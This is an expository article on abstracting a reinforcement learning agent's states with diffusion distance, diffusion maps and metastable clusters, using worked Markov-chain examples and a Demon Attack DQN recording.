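# Diffusion Distance and Metastable Clusters for Abstracting the States of a Reinforcement Learning Agent

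## What does it mean to abstract the states of an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. State abstraction means sorting the many situations, or states, the agent can meet into a few groups and treating each group as a single state. This can help the agent learn faster because it has fewer states to learn about. It can also give people a short account of what a trained agent does.

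One family of methods groups two states together if the agent tends to end up in the same places from either one. Diffusion distance measures how much two states differ in where the agent is likely to end up, and metastable sets are groups of states that the agent rarely leaves. Both ideas have long been used to study molecules and other physical systems. Sun, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data*, applied them to a recording of a neural network playing a video game.

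That recording shows why an abstraction is useful. It comes from a deep Q-network, which estimates how much future reward each available action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. The network was playing Demon Attack, an Atari game in which waves of demons attack from above while the player dodges and fires back with a laser cannon. The recording contains the activity of the network's last hidden layer, the final stage of processing before the estimates come out, over 47,936 time steps from 130 games. Each step has 512 numbers, which makes about 24.5 million numbers, far too many for a person to read. Someone who wants to know how the agent plays would rather have a list of perhaps ten situations, such as waiting for the next wave or dodging with a demon close overhead, and how often play moves from one to another.

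### States, actions and policies

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe an agent and its environment as interacting in a loop. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a full description of the present situation, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. The sequence of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. In many tasks, the loop splits into episodes, such as separate plays of a game, each starting from a state that does not depend on how the previous one ended.

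A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of this loop, made up of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) also includes the probability of starting in each state and a discount factor, a number below one that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

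The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A single frame of Demon Attack does not meet this requirement because it does not show which way a demon is moving. Abel notes that the usual solution is to combine the last few time steps into one larger state. The deep Q-network does something like this by taking several recent frames as its input.

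The agent chooses an action in each state according to a rule called its policy. A policy may specify a single action or assign probabilities to several.

The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, which is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go back and recharge. A search that starts on a high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and otherwise drops it to low. Waiting does not change the charge, and recharging always restores it to high. Each can gives a reward of 1, and running the battery flat gives a reward of −3, because a person then has to rescue the robot.

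### Fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process that moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on where it is now. It has no actions and no choices. A decision process becomes a Markov chain as soon as the policy stops changing, because one can then average over the actions. Write T(y|x,a) for the probability that action a leads from state x to state y, and μ(a|x) for the probability that the policy picks a in x. (Reinforcement learning texts usually write the policy as π, but texts on Markov chains need that letter for something else.) The probability of moving from x to y is then

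$$p(y|x) = \sum_a \mu(a|x)\,T(y|x,a).$$

The chain with these probabilities is called the policy-induced chain. It describes the agent and the environment together, without separating their contributions.

The can-collecting robot's Markov chain depends heavily on its policy. If α is 0.9 and the robot searches on a high charge and recharges on a low one, the chain goes from high to low with probability 0.1 and always returns to high on the next step. In the long run, the robot spends one step in eleven on a low charge. If the robot instead waits when the charge is low, it stays there for good after the first drop, because waiting never restores the charge. The office, the battery and the available actions are the same in both cases, but the two chains are very different. A summary of an agent's states therefore applies to one policy, and a recording made while the agent was still learning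 would mix the chains of many policies.

The reward also no longer appears in the formula for the transition probabilities, but it still affects them because it shaped the policy during training.

A recording provides evidence about p(y|x) as pairs of successive states, where each pair is one observed move. The Demon Attack recording yields 47,806 pairs if we exclude the jumps from the end of one game to the start of the next. We can also keep those jumps and count each restart as a move, which turns the separate games into a single process that never ends. Instead of pairing successive states, we can pair each state with the one ten or a hundred steps later. The number of steps between the two states in a pair is called the lag.

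### A short vocabulary for chains

*Markov Chains and Mixing Times* (Levin and Peres, 2017) opens with a frog that lives on two lily pads, east and west, each with its own biased coin. Every morning the frog tosses the coin of the pad it is on and jumps to the other pad if the coin lands heads. Suppose the east coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the west coin with probability 0.1. These two numbers are enough to illustrate nearly every term used in the theory of diffusion distance.

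The **transition matrix** P is the table of one-step probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Here it is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

with east first. Each row sums to one, since the frog has to be somewhere tomorrow. Multiplying P by itself t times gives the probabilities for a lag of t days. When states are points in a continuous space, as with 512 real numbers, no table can list them all, and a **transition kernel** p(y|x) takes over. For each x it gives a probability density over y. A particle jittering on a line might have a bell curve centred near its present position as its kernel.

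The **stationary distribution** π gives the long-run share of time spent in each state. The frog spends a third of its days on the east pad and two thirds on the west. One more day does not change these shares, because 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.1 is again 1/3. In symbols, πP = π. A finite chain settles to a single stationary distribution from every start if each state can eventually reach every other and the chain does not cycle through groups of states in a fixed order. A walker that starts on one stone in a ring of ten and hops one place left or right at each step alternates between even and odd stones, so its distribution never settles.

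The **mixing time** measures how long the settling takes. It is the first t at which, from every starting state, the probability of any event after t steps is within 1/4 of its probability under π. The cut-off of 1/4 is a convention. The frog's worst start is the east pad, from which the largest difference in any event's probability is about 0.33 after two days and 0.23 after three, so the mixing time is three days.

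An **eigenvector** of P gives each state a score such that the expected score one step later is the current score times a fixed number, called the **eigenvalue**. If the east pad has a score of 2 and the west pad has a score of −1, tomorrow's expected score is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 from the east and 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 from the west. Both are 0.7 times today's score, so 0.7 is an eigenvalue. The gap between the frog's distribution and π is also multiplied by 0.7 each day, so the influence of the frog's starting point would fade more slowly if this eigenvalue were closer to one. Every chain also has an eigenvalue of exactly one, whose eigenvector gives every state the same score.

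A chain is **reversible** if, once it has settled, it looks statistically the same run forwards or backwards. Formally, π(x)p(y|x) = π(y)p(x|y) for every pair of states, so transitions from x to y are as frequent as transitions from y to x. The frog's chain is reversible because 1/3 × 0.2 = 2/3 × 0.1. A random walk on a ring that favors clockwise steps is not, because it favors counterclockwise steps when run backwards. Much of the classical theory of diffusion distance assumes reversibility, which a trained agent pursuing a goal does not obviously satisfy.

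### Many states into few

Abel defines a state abstraction as a function φ that assigns each original state to an abstract state. The definition does not require grouped states to be similar or close to each other, and it does not fix the number of groups. Four states can therefore be grouped in 15 ways, and ten states in 115,975. Choosing among these groupings requires a principle, which depends on what the abstraction is for.

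In one of Abel's examples, a hiker who wants to get back to a tent in a forest can manage with six abstract places, including the bridge and the camp, and can ignore the clouds, the birds and the exact number of paces to the river. In another, an agent has to reach the exit at the far end of a wide hallway. Its position is a cell in an N by M grid, but only the distance along the hallway matters for getting out. An abstraction can keep that distance and drop the sideways position, which reduces N × M states to M.

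This abstraction keeps everything an agent needs to leave the hallway, but discards what an engineer would need to check whether the agent scrapes along the left wall. Abel is concerned with agents that still have to learn, and wants abstractions that are easy to discover and that help an agent quickly learn a policy that earns high reward. A person studying a trained agent, by contrast, needs few enough groups to inspect, and should be able to use the agent's current group to predict much about where it will go next.

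A drawback of grouping is that the sequence of groups may not be a Markov chain, even when the sequence of states is one. This is because the chance of moving from one group to another can depend on which state in the current group the agent occupies. Abel's abstract decision process addresses this by averaging over the states in each group with a chosen set of weights. The resulting model may be inaccurate in detail but still useful.

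### A chain with two rooms

A chain with four states is enough to follow the main calculations by hand. An agent moves between two rooms, A and B, and each room has a left and a right side. A state is a pair (room, position). At each step the room flips with probability 0.02 and, independently, the position flips with probability 0.3. With the states in the order (A, left), (A, right), (B, left), (B, right), the transition matrix is

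$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.686 & 0.294 & 0.014 & 0.006 \\ 0.294 & 0.686 & 0.006 & 0.014 \\ 0.014 & 0.006 & 0.686 & 0.294 \\ 0.006 & 0.014 & 0.294 & 0.686 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first entry, for example, is the probability that neither flip happens, 0.98 × 0.7. The rows and columns all sum to one, so the stationary distribution is uniform, and the agent spends a quarter of its time in each state in the long run. It changes rooms with probability 0.02 per step, so it stays in a room for 50 steps on average. An abstraction with two states could keep only the room or only the position.

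### Where the trajectories come from

The same calculations apply to any sequence of states, but the interpretation of the result depends on where the sequence came from. Studies in this field use three different sources.

In a random exploratory walk, the agent ignores reward and picks its actions at random. Abel uses such an actor as a baseline in a small grid world with eleven open cells, where one cell gives a reward of 1, another gives -1, and entering either ends the episode. The actor chooses uniformly among four moves and receives negative reward on average, because the bad cell is easier to reach than the good one. Its trajectories still map the environment by showing which cells are adjacent and which are hard to reach, but they contain no information about what a competent agent would do.

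A trained policy produces a different record of the same grid. If moves never slip, an agent that has learned a shortest route from the starting corner to the good cell visits only six of the eleven cells. Clusters computed from its trajectories reflect the agent's habits as well as the layout. They leave out the cells it avoids, which can be a problem when we want to know how it would behave there.

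A recording of a trained network's internal activity, such as the Demon Attack recording, comes from the same kind of run, but the state is now the vector of 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer instead of the contents of the screen. The network computes these numbers from the screen to estimate future reward, so they are useful for studying which distinctions the network makes. However, they may not satisfy the Markov assumption, even if the game itself does. Two screens with different futures could produce the same activity, and then the activity alone would not be enough to predict what follows. Sun and colleagues assume a Markov process in their theory and apply the method to the hidden layer on that basis.

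## How does diffusion distance compare the futures of two states?

If the agent of the two-room chain starts in (A, left), it has a 0.83 probability of being in room A ten steps later, and it is about equally likely to be on the left or the right. The forecast from (A, right) is almost the same. From (B, left), the probability of being in room A is 0.17. Diffusion distance measures the difference between two such forecasts as a single number, which is small when they nearly match.

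Coifman, Lafon and colleagues at Yale University introduced diffusion distance in *Geometric diffusions as a tool for harmonic analysis* (2005) as a way to find structure in large data sets. *Diffusion maps* (Coifman and Lafon, 2006) set out the theory at length. The name comes from the physics of heat, which spreads from a warm point to the points around it. Two points are close if heat released at one soon spreads over the same points as heat released at the other.

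### The definition

For two starting states x and z and a lag of t steps, the squared diffusion distance is

$$D_t^2(x,z) = \sum_y \frac{\big(p_t(y|x) - p_t(y|z)\big)^2}{\pi(y)}.$$

Here p_t(y|x) is the probability that a chain starting in x is in state y after t steps. It is the entry for x and y in the t-th power of the transition matrix. The sum runs over every state y. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling. In a continuous state space, an integral replaces the sum.

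The frog on its two lily pads illustrates the division by π(y). The probability that the frog is on the east pad the next day is 0.8 if it starts on the east pad and 0.1 if it starts on the west pad, a difference of 0.7. The difference for the west pad is also 0.7, because the probabilities from each starting pad sum to one. The frog spends a third of its days on the east pad and two thirds on the west, so the squared difference of 0.49 is divided by 1/3 for the east pad, which gives 1.47, and by 2/3 for the west pad, which gives 0.735. The distance D₁ is the square root of their sum, about 1.48.

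A given difference in probability therefore counts for more in a state that the chain seldom visits. Lafon and Lee (2006), in *Diffusion Maps and Coarse-Graining*, describe the weight in these terms, as a heavier penalty on discrepancies where the data are sparse. The reason for wanting such a penalty is easier to see if we move π inside the square:

$$D_t^2(x,z) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left(\frac{p_t(y|x)}{\pi(y)} - \frac{p_t(y|z)}{\pi(y)}\right)^2.$$

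Each fraction compares the probability of y after a particular start with its long-run probability, π(y). If an agent normally spends 1% of its time in a state, a start that raises this to 2% doubles it, whereas a rise from 50% to 51% is hardly informative. But a short recording gives a poor estimate of π(y) for rare states, and dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies the error.

One could also measure the difference between two forecasts in other ways, such as by adding up the absolute differences. Sun and colleagues use unweighted squared differences over a single step. Lafon and Lee prefer the squared form because it connects the distance to the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the chain.

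### From forecasts to eigenvectors

The connection is a theorem about reversible chains, for which π(x)p(y|x) = π(y)p(x|y). Nadler, Lafon and colleagues (2005), in *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Eigenfunctions of Fokker-Planck Operators*, prove it in a few lines. The proof starts by rescaling the transition matrix:

$$a(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(y)}}\;p(y|x) = \frac{\pi(x)\,p(y|x)}{\sqrt{\pi(x)\,\pi(y)}}.$$

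Because the chain is reversible, swapping x and y does not change the numerator, so this new matrix is symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_j and a full set of eigenvectors v_j that are perpendicular to one another and have length one. It equals the sum of the terms λ_j v_j(x)v_j(y). Running the chain for t steps raises each eigenvalue to the power t and leaves the eigenvectors as they were. Undoing the rescaling then gives

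$$p_t(y|x) = \sum_{j \ge 0} \lambda_j^t\,\psi_j(x)\,\varphi_j(y), \qquad \psi_j = \frac{v_j}{\sqrt{\pi}}, \quad \varphi_j = v_j\sqrt{\pi}.$$

The ψ_j are the scores from the eigenvectors of the original transition matrix, and the φ_j are fixed patterns over the destinations y. Every forecast is therefore a mixture of the same patterns, and the starting state affects only how much of each it contains. The eigenvalues λ_j are in order of decreasing size, starting with λ₀ = 1.

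If we subtract the forecast for z from the forecast for x, the patterns stay the same and the scores subtract:

$$p_t(y|x) - p_t(y|z) = \sum_{j \ge 0} \lambda_j^t\,\big(\psi_j(x) - \psi_j(z)\big)\,\varphi_j(y).$$

Squaring this sum produces a term for every pair of patterns, each containing a product φ_j(y)φ_k(y). Dividing by π(y) turns that product into v_j(y)v_k(y). Summed over y, this is zero if j and k differ and one if they are the same, so all the mixed terms disappear. The term for j = 0 also disappears, because ψ₀ gives every state the same score. What remains is the theorem:

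$$D_t^2(x,z) = \sum_{j \ge 1} \lambda_j^{2t}\,\big(\psi_j(x) - \psi_j(z)\big)^2.$$

Nadler and colleagues call the weight 1/π essential because it removes the mixed terms. If the chain is not reversible, some mixed terms generally remain, but the definition of the distance still applies.

We can check the theorem on the frog's chain. Apart from λ₀, its only eigenvalue is 0.7, with scores of 2 for the east pad and −1 for the west. The theorem requires scores whose mean square under π is one, so we divide both by √2. They then differ by 3/√2, so the distance is 0.7 × 3/√2, again about 1.48.

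### The two rooms

The two-room chain has four states and therefore four eigenvalues. The room flips with probability 0.02, which gives an eigenvalue of 1 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.96. The position flips with probability 0.3, which gives 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Because the two flips are independent, the product of these eigenvalues, 0.96 × 0.4 = 0.384, is also an eigenvalue. The fourth is 1.

The eigenvector for 0.96 has a score of +1 in room A and −1 in room B, and the eigenvector for 0.4 has a score of +1 on the left and −1 on the right. Each score in the eigenvector for 0.384 is the product of these two. The states (A, left) and (A, right) have the same score in the first eigenvector and differ by 2 in the other two, so their squared distance is 4(0.4^(2t) + 0.384^(2t)). The squared distance between (A, left) and (B, left) is 4(0.96^(2t) + 0.384^(2t)).

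| Lag t | Two positions in one room | Same position in different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.00025 | 1.33 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.034 |

At lag zero the agent has not moved, and any two different states are equally far apart. After one step, the rooms are further apart than the two sides of a room. After ten steps, the distance between rooms is more than five thousand times the distance between the two sides of a room, because the agent's position depends very little on which side it started on, but it has probably not changed rooms. After a hundred steps, its position also depends very little on which room it started in.

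### The diffusion map

The theorem has the form of Pythagoras's formula, so it also provides a way to draw the states as points. If state x gets the coordinates

$$\Psi_t(x) = \big(\lambda_1^t\psi_1(x),\; \lambda_2^t\psi_2(x),\; \lambda_3^t\psi_3(x),\; \dots\big),$$

then the straight-line distance between two points is exactly the diffusion distance between their states. This set of coordinates is the diffusion map.

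A full map has only one coordinate fewer than there are states, but most of the coordinates are usually tiny. Coifman and Lafon keep those for which |λ_j|^t exceeds a chosen fraction of |λ₁|^t. With a fraction of one tenth, this rule keeps all three coordinates of the two-room chain at lags of one and two, and only the room coordinate from a lag of three onwards. How quickly the eigenvalues fall depends on the chain. They do not fall at all if no state leads to any other, and all except λ₀ are zero if every state leads to every state with equal probability.

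Lafon and Lee give an example using 1,004 words from 1,161 articles in *Science News*. They described each word by 1,161 numbers, each reflecting how strongly the word was associated with one article. At t = 4, the factor for the tenth coordinate was less than a tenth of the factor for the first, so about ten coordinates could replace the original 1,161. Words from different subjects, such as medicine and astronomy, ended up in different parts of the map.

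Many methods use the eigenvectors alone as coordinates, without the factors λ_j^t. In the two-room chain, the complete set of unscaled eigenvectors puts every pair of states 2.83 apart, as at lag zero, so the distances no longer separate the rooms. Some reinforcement learning agents receive extra reward for getting closer to a goal, with closeness measured in unscaled eigenvector coordinates. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows mazes where the position nearer to the goal is further from it in these coordinates than another position is, which makes learning harder.

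Noé and Clementi (2015), in *Kinetic distance and kinetic maps from molecular dynamics simulation*, compared scaled and unscaled coordinates on a simulation of a small protein with 174 input coordinates. They found that Markov models built from the scaled coordinates captured the protein's slow changes of shape better than models built from two, six or all of the unscaled ones. Thirteen scaled coordinates accounted for 95% of the variation in distance.

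Nadler and colleagues also prove that no other choice of k coordinates gives a smaller average error. Suppose we approximate every forecast by the stationary distribution plus a mixture of k patterns, choosing both the patterns and the amounts. We measure the error of each forecast by the squared difference weighted by 1/π, and average over starting states according to π. The first k eigenvectors, scaled by λ_j^t, minimize this average, and the remaining error is the sum of λ_j^(2t) over the discarded coordinates. In the two-room chain at a lag of one, keeping only the room leaves an error of 0.31, and keeping only the position leaves 1.07. At a lag of ten, the error is 0.000000016 with only the room and 0.44 with only the position.

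Because this is an average over the states the chain usually occupies, a few coordinates can give good predictions overall but poor ones from a rare state. McGibbon, Husic and Pande (2016), in *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics*, use a stricter criterion. They look for the single coordinate that minimizes the largest prediction error over all possible starting distributions. For reversible chains, this coordinate is the same leading eigenvector, and because of the 1/π weight it is the best choice at every prediction horizon.

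### Choosing the lag

The lag sets the scale at which the distance distinguishes states. Coifman and Lafon show this with 900 points in the plane that form three clusters, two of them close together, and a random walk that tends to step between nearby points. After 8 steps the walk is still likely to be in the cluster where it began, and the transition matrix shows three separate blocks. After 64 steps the two neighbouring clusters form one block. After 1,024 steps the walk's position no longer depends on where it began, and the whole matrix is a single block.

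These answers are equally correct. In the two-room chain, a lag of ten suits someone who only wants to know which room the agent is in, and a lag of one suits someone who also needs its position.

Commute time combines all lags, so it doesn't require choosing one. It is the average number of steps the chain takes to go from one state to another and back. It divides each squared difference in eigenvector scores by 1 − λ_j, while diffusion distance multiplies it by λ_j^(2t). The commute time is about 13 steps between two positions in one room and about 106 between the same position in different rooms. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) uses coordinates of this kind, computed from a policy's transitions, to help an agent plan. But commute time mixes fast and slow differences in fixed proportions, whereas diffusion distance with a long enough lag removes the fast ones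 almost entirely.

### An invented walk or the agent's own transitions

So far we have taken the transition matrix as given. There are two very different ways to obtain one, and people call both results "diffusion maps".

The original method invents a random walk on the data points. It measures the similarity of each pair with a kernel, typically

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

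which is close to one for points much nearer than √ε and close to zero for points much further apart. Dividing k(x,y) by the sum of all the similarities of x gives the probability of stepping from x to y. The points can be photographs or words, and nothing has to move. Since the kernel is symmetric, this similarity walk is always reversible, and it spends most time at points that have many close neighbours.

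The other method uses the transitions observed in a recording. Noé and Clementi do this for molecules and call the result kinetic distance, because the process that produced the data need not be a diffusion. Sun and colleagues also use recorded transitions. Their method can involve Gaussian kernels too, but they use the kernels to describe each state and the recorded transitions to estimate where the process goes next.

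Only the recorded transitions measure an agent's dynamics directly. Shuffling the frames of the recording makes the observed transitions meaningless but leaves the similarity walk unchanged, because that walk doesn't depend on their order. McGibbon and colleagues point out that, in molecular simulations, a diffusion map built from similarity doesn't account for how long the molecule took to get from one shape to another, so it gives no straightforward estimate of timescales. The t in such a map counts steps of the similarity walk, and ten of those steps need not correspond to ten moves in a game.

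The error can also reverse which states appear close. Suppose the two rooms lie side by side with a thin wall between them. Matching positions are 1 metre apart across the wall, and the left and right sides of each room are 3 metres apart. A similarity walk on these four locations, with ε = 4 square metres, has an eigenvalue of 0.81 for position and 0.12 for room. At t = 10, the diffusion distance is 0.24 between the two positions in one room and about two billionths between the same position in different rooms. Someone who took this walk for the agent's behaviour would wrongly conclude that the agent passes freely through the wall and rarely crosses a room. The agent actually changes sides every three or four steps and stays in a room for fifty.

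The two methods can agree under special conditions. In *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Reaction Coordinates of Dynamical Systems*, Nadler, Lafon and colleagues (2008) consider a particle that drifts downhill in an energy landscape U while being randomly kicked. The similarity walk recovers the slow patterns of the particle's real motion if the data include enough samples from its long-run distribution and one first adjusts the kernel for their density in a particular way. Without the adjustment, the walk behaves like a particle in the landscape 2U, where every energy barrier is twice as high. There is no obvious reason to expect a game-playing agent to move like such a particle.

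The same problem arises in neuroscience. *Universality of macroscopic neuronal dynamics in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2017), a study of neural activity in a small worm, rejects the standard diffusion map because the map ignores time, and instead builds an asymmetric transition matrix from the recorded sequence. But the older meaning is still in use. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) motivates the diffusion map by the slow motions of molecules, then constructs it from a similarity kernel alone. It is therefore worth checking where the transition probabilities in a diffusion map of an agent's states came from.

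### Straight lines and shortest paths

Straight-line distance between raw states measures how similar the states look, regardless of where they lead. Lafon and Lee illustrate the problem with the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions so that its layers lie close together. When they sorted its points into four groups by straight-line distance, some groups crossed the gap between layers, whereas the groups they made with diffusion coordinates followed the sheet.

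Shortest-path distance follows the available routes, but a single route is enough to make two states close, no matter how unlikely it is. In the two-room chain, every state can reach every other in one step, so shortest-path distance doesn't separate the rooms. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) trains a model to estimate a distance of this type, the smallest number of actions that can take an agent from one state to another. This distance is useful for reaching a goal quickly because it depends on what the agent could do. Diffusion distance on a policy-induced chain instead depends on where the agent is likely to go under that policy.

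Diffusion distance can also be small between states that are more than one step apart. For example, suppose two small side rooms open onto the same hallway, and the agent always steps into the hallway on its next move. The shortest path between the rooms takes two steps, but their diffusion distance at a lag of one is zero because the agent reaches the same place from either room.

Lafon and Lee tested how noise affects shortest-path distance and diffusion distance. They generated 1,000 spirals in the plane, each with different random errors in its points, and linked every pair of points closer than a fixed threshold. They measured both distances between the same two reference points, A and B, on every spiral. On some spirals, a few stray points between neighbouring arms created a shortcut that made the shortest path much shorter. Across the 1,000 spirals, the standard deviation of the shortest-path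 distance was 42% of its mean, compared with 7% for diffusion distance at t = 600. Diffusion distance takes account of all the paths that the walk might follow, and most of them go round the spiral, so the few that use a shortcut have little effect.

The test used one shape, one long lag and a similarity walk, so it does not show how stable the distance would be when estimated from an agent's recorded transitions. Low variation alone also does not make a distance useful, since a measure that gave every pair of points the same value would have none. The averaging that reduces the effect of stray points would also reduce the effect of a real shortcut that the agent seldom takes, such as a rare slip that ends the game.

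## Why do slow patterns in a Markov chain reveal metastable clusters?

In the two-room chain, the side of the room where the agent started no longer affects the forecast after a few steps, but the agent stays in the same room for fifty steps on average. Each room is therefore a metastable set, a group of states that the process leaves slowly compared with how fast it moves around inside. Metastability depends on the ratio between these two time scales. If the average stay were still fifty steps but the agent needed five hundred to cross a room, most visits would end before it reached the other side. Its chance of leaving could then depend heavily on where it was in the room, which would make the room a poor abstract state.

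### Ridges and narrow tubes

Nadler and colleagues analyse two physical systems with metastable sets. One is the randomly kicked particle, here in an energy landscape with several wells. The particle settles quickly near the bottom of a well and stays there until an unlikely run of kicks carries it over a ridge. In *Fundamental Limitations of Spectral Clustering*, Nadler and Galun use a formula from chemistry in which the average time before a crossing grows exponentially with the height of the ridge.

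When the kicks are weak, the particle's chance of leaving the well in the next moment does not depend on how long it has been there. We can then treat the whole well as a single state of a Markov chain, as abstraction requires.

In the other system, a particle wanders through two large containers joined by a narrow tube. No ridge holds it back, and it is equally likely to be at any point, so the density of its positions doesn't reveal two groups. It still takes a long time to change containers because it rarely reaches the tube's opening. The crossing rate is on the order of the tube's radius divided by the containers' volume, so halving the radius roughly doubles the wait.

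A game-playing agent could have metastable sets for either reason. It might tend to turn back from the states between two situations, or it might rarely encounter the event that leads from one to the other.

### Why k regions give k eigenvalues near one

Suppose we lock the door between the two rooms, so the agent never changes rooms. The eigenvalue for the room rises from 0.96 to 1, because an agent that starts in room A keeps the same score forever. The eigenvalue for the position stays at 0.4. A chain made of k sealed regions has the eigenvalue 1 exactly k times, and for each region we can choose an eigenvector that is 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere.

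*Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics* (2008), which looks for metastable sets in recordings of brain activity, treats nearly sealed regions as a small disturbance of the fully sealed case. Allowing rare transitions between the regions changes the eigenvalues only slightly. Of the k eigenvalues that equaled 1, one stays at exactly 1, as in every chain, and the other k − 1 drop just below it. The eigenvalues for movement inside the regions stay well below 1. The space between the two groups is the spectral gap, and the number of eigenvalues above it is the number of metastable sets.

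The eigenvectors above the gap are almost constant within each region. This follows from the theorem that writes the squared diffusion distance as a sum over eigenvectors. No single term can exceed the whole sum, so for any two states x and z,

$$|\psi_j(x) - \psi_j(z)| \le \frac{D_t(x,z)}{|\lambda_j|^t}.$$

If the chain mixes quickly inside a region, D_t(x,z) soon becomes tiny for any two states x and z in that region. If λ_j is close to 1, the denominator is still large at that lag, so the two states' scores must be nearly equal. In the two-room chain at a lag of ten, the distance between the two sides of a room is 0.00025 and 0.96¹⁰ is 0.66, so the scores for the room can differ by at most 0.0004 between the two sides, and they are actually equal. For the position, 0.4¹⁰ is only 0.0001, so the formula allows the scores to differ by as much as 2.4.

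A slow eigenvector is therefore nearly constant within each cluster and changes sharply between clusters. In the examples of Nadler and colleagues, the sharp changes occur at the ridge between wells or in the tube between containers.

Spectral clustering, a common way to group data points by the eigenvectors of a similarity walk, relies on the same structure. *Transfer operators on graphs* (2023) describes spectral clustering of an undirected graph as equivalent to finding metastable sets of a reversible process. One version looks for the division into two groups with the smallest "normalized cut". *Learning by Unsupervised Nonlinear Diffusion* (Maggioni and Murphy, 2018) cites a theorem that this cut is the probability of stepping from the first group to the second plus the probability of stepping back. Dividing the two-room chain by room gives 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, and dividing it by position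 gives 0.6. Finding the smallest cut exactly is too slow for large data sets, so spectral clustering uses eigenvectors to approximate it.

### From eigenvalues to time scales

An eigenvalue becomes easier to interpret when we convert it to a number of steps. The implied time scale of an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1 is

$$-\frac{1}{\ln \lambda},$$

the number of steps after which the pattern has shrunk to about 37% of its initial strength. In the two-room chain it is about 24.5 steps for switching rooms and 1.1 steps for switching positions. If λ comes from a transition matrix with a lag of τ steps, the formula is −τ/ln λ. At a lag of ten, the eigenvalue for the room is 0.66, and the time scale is still 24.5. Researchers use this agreement between lags as a check on a model estimated from data.

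Gaps are also easier to see in time scales than in eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.99 differ by only 0.009, but they correspond to time scales of about 1,000 and 100 steps.

The time scale for switching rooms is only half the average stay of 50 steps, because exits in both directions help erase the influence of the starting room. If a chain leaves its two regions with probabilities a and b per step, the eigenvalue is 1 − a − b, so two equally likely exits erase that influence twice as fast as one. For the frog on its lily pads, the eigenvalue is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7.

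If one region is much harder to leave than the other, exits from it add little to 1 − λ, which is then close to one divided by the mean stay in the other region. Nadler and colleagues give the corresponding result for a landscape with many wells and weak kicks. The slowest rate is one divided by the mean time the particle takes to cross the highest ridge on its way to the deepest well. Each other slow rate corresponds to the mean exit time from another well into the deepest one.

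### Markov state models of proteins

Molecular simulation has made the most use of these ideas. A protein's atoms constantly vibrate and collide with the surrounding water, but the whole molecule rarely changes shape. In a companion paper, Nadler and colleagues describe such systems as having a few slow time scales for moving between metastable states and many fast ones for fluctuations within them. A full description of the molecule needs the position of every atom, but a few variables can describe its slow changes.

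A Markov state model summarises a simulation of this kind. Researchers sort the recorded shapes into many small groups (microstates) and count how often the molecule moves between microstates over a chosen lag. The eigenvalues of the resulting transition matrix give the time scales of the slow changes, and its eigenvectors show which microstates are involved. They can then merge the microstates into a few metastable sets.

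Many models form microstates by grouping shapes according to how far apart the matching atoms are, which assumes that similar shapes lead to similar futures. *Learning Kinetic Distance Metrics for Markov State Models of Protein Conformational Dynamics* (2013) replaces this with a distance learned from how quickly the molecule moves between shapes. The new distance allowed models with fewer states. In two very long simulations of a small protein called the FiP35 WW domain, it revealed slow, millisecond-scale changes near the folded shape that earlier analyses had missed.

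### Soft memberships with PCCA+

Some states do not clearly belong to any metastable set. Suppose a doorway, itself a separate state, connects two rooms. The agent steps from either room into the doorway with probability 0.02. From the doorway, it goes to room A with probability 0.7 and to room B with probability 0.3. The slow eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.98, has a score of 3 in room A, −7 in room B and 0 in the doorway.

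An early method called Perron cluster cluster analysis (PCCA) sorted states by the signs of their scores, so it couldn't place the doorway, whose score is 0. Its successor, PCCA+, gives each state a degree of membership in every set. For two sets, it stretches and shifts the slow eigenvector so that its scores run from 0 to 1. The membership in room A becomes 1 for room A, 0 for room B and (0 + 7)/(3 + 7) = 0.7 for the doorway, which is also the agent's chance of going from the doorway to room A next. K-means, which Sun and colleagues use, would put the doorway entirely in room A because its score is nearer to 3 than to −7.

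For k sets, PCCA+ plots each state as a point whose coordinates are its scores in the k − 1 slow, non-constant eigenvectors. If the sets are strongly metastable, the points gather near k corners, which form a triangle for three sets and a tetrahedron for four. *Assessing transition rates as functions of environmental variables* (2022) interprets the corners as a molecule's stable shapes and the points along the edges as transitions between them.

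*Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) uses the "inner simplex" version of the algorithm, which takes the k most distant points as the corners. Other versions adjust the corners to fit the whole cloud as closely as possible. The algorithm then writes each point as a weighted average of the corners. The weights add up to one, and they are the point's memberships.

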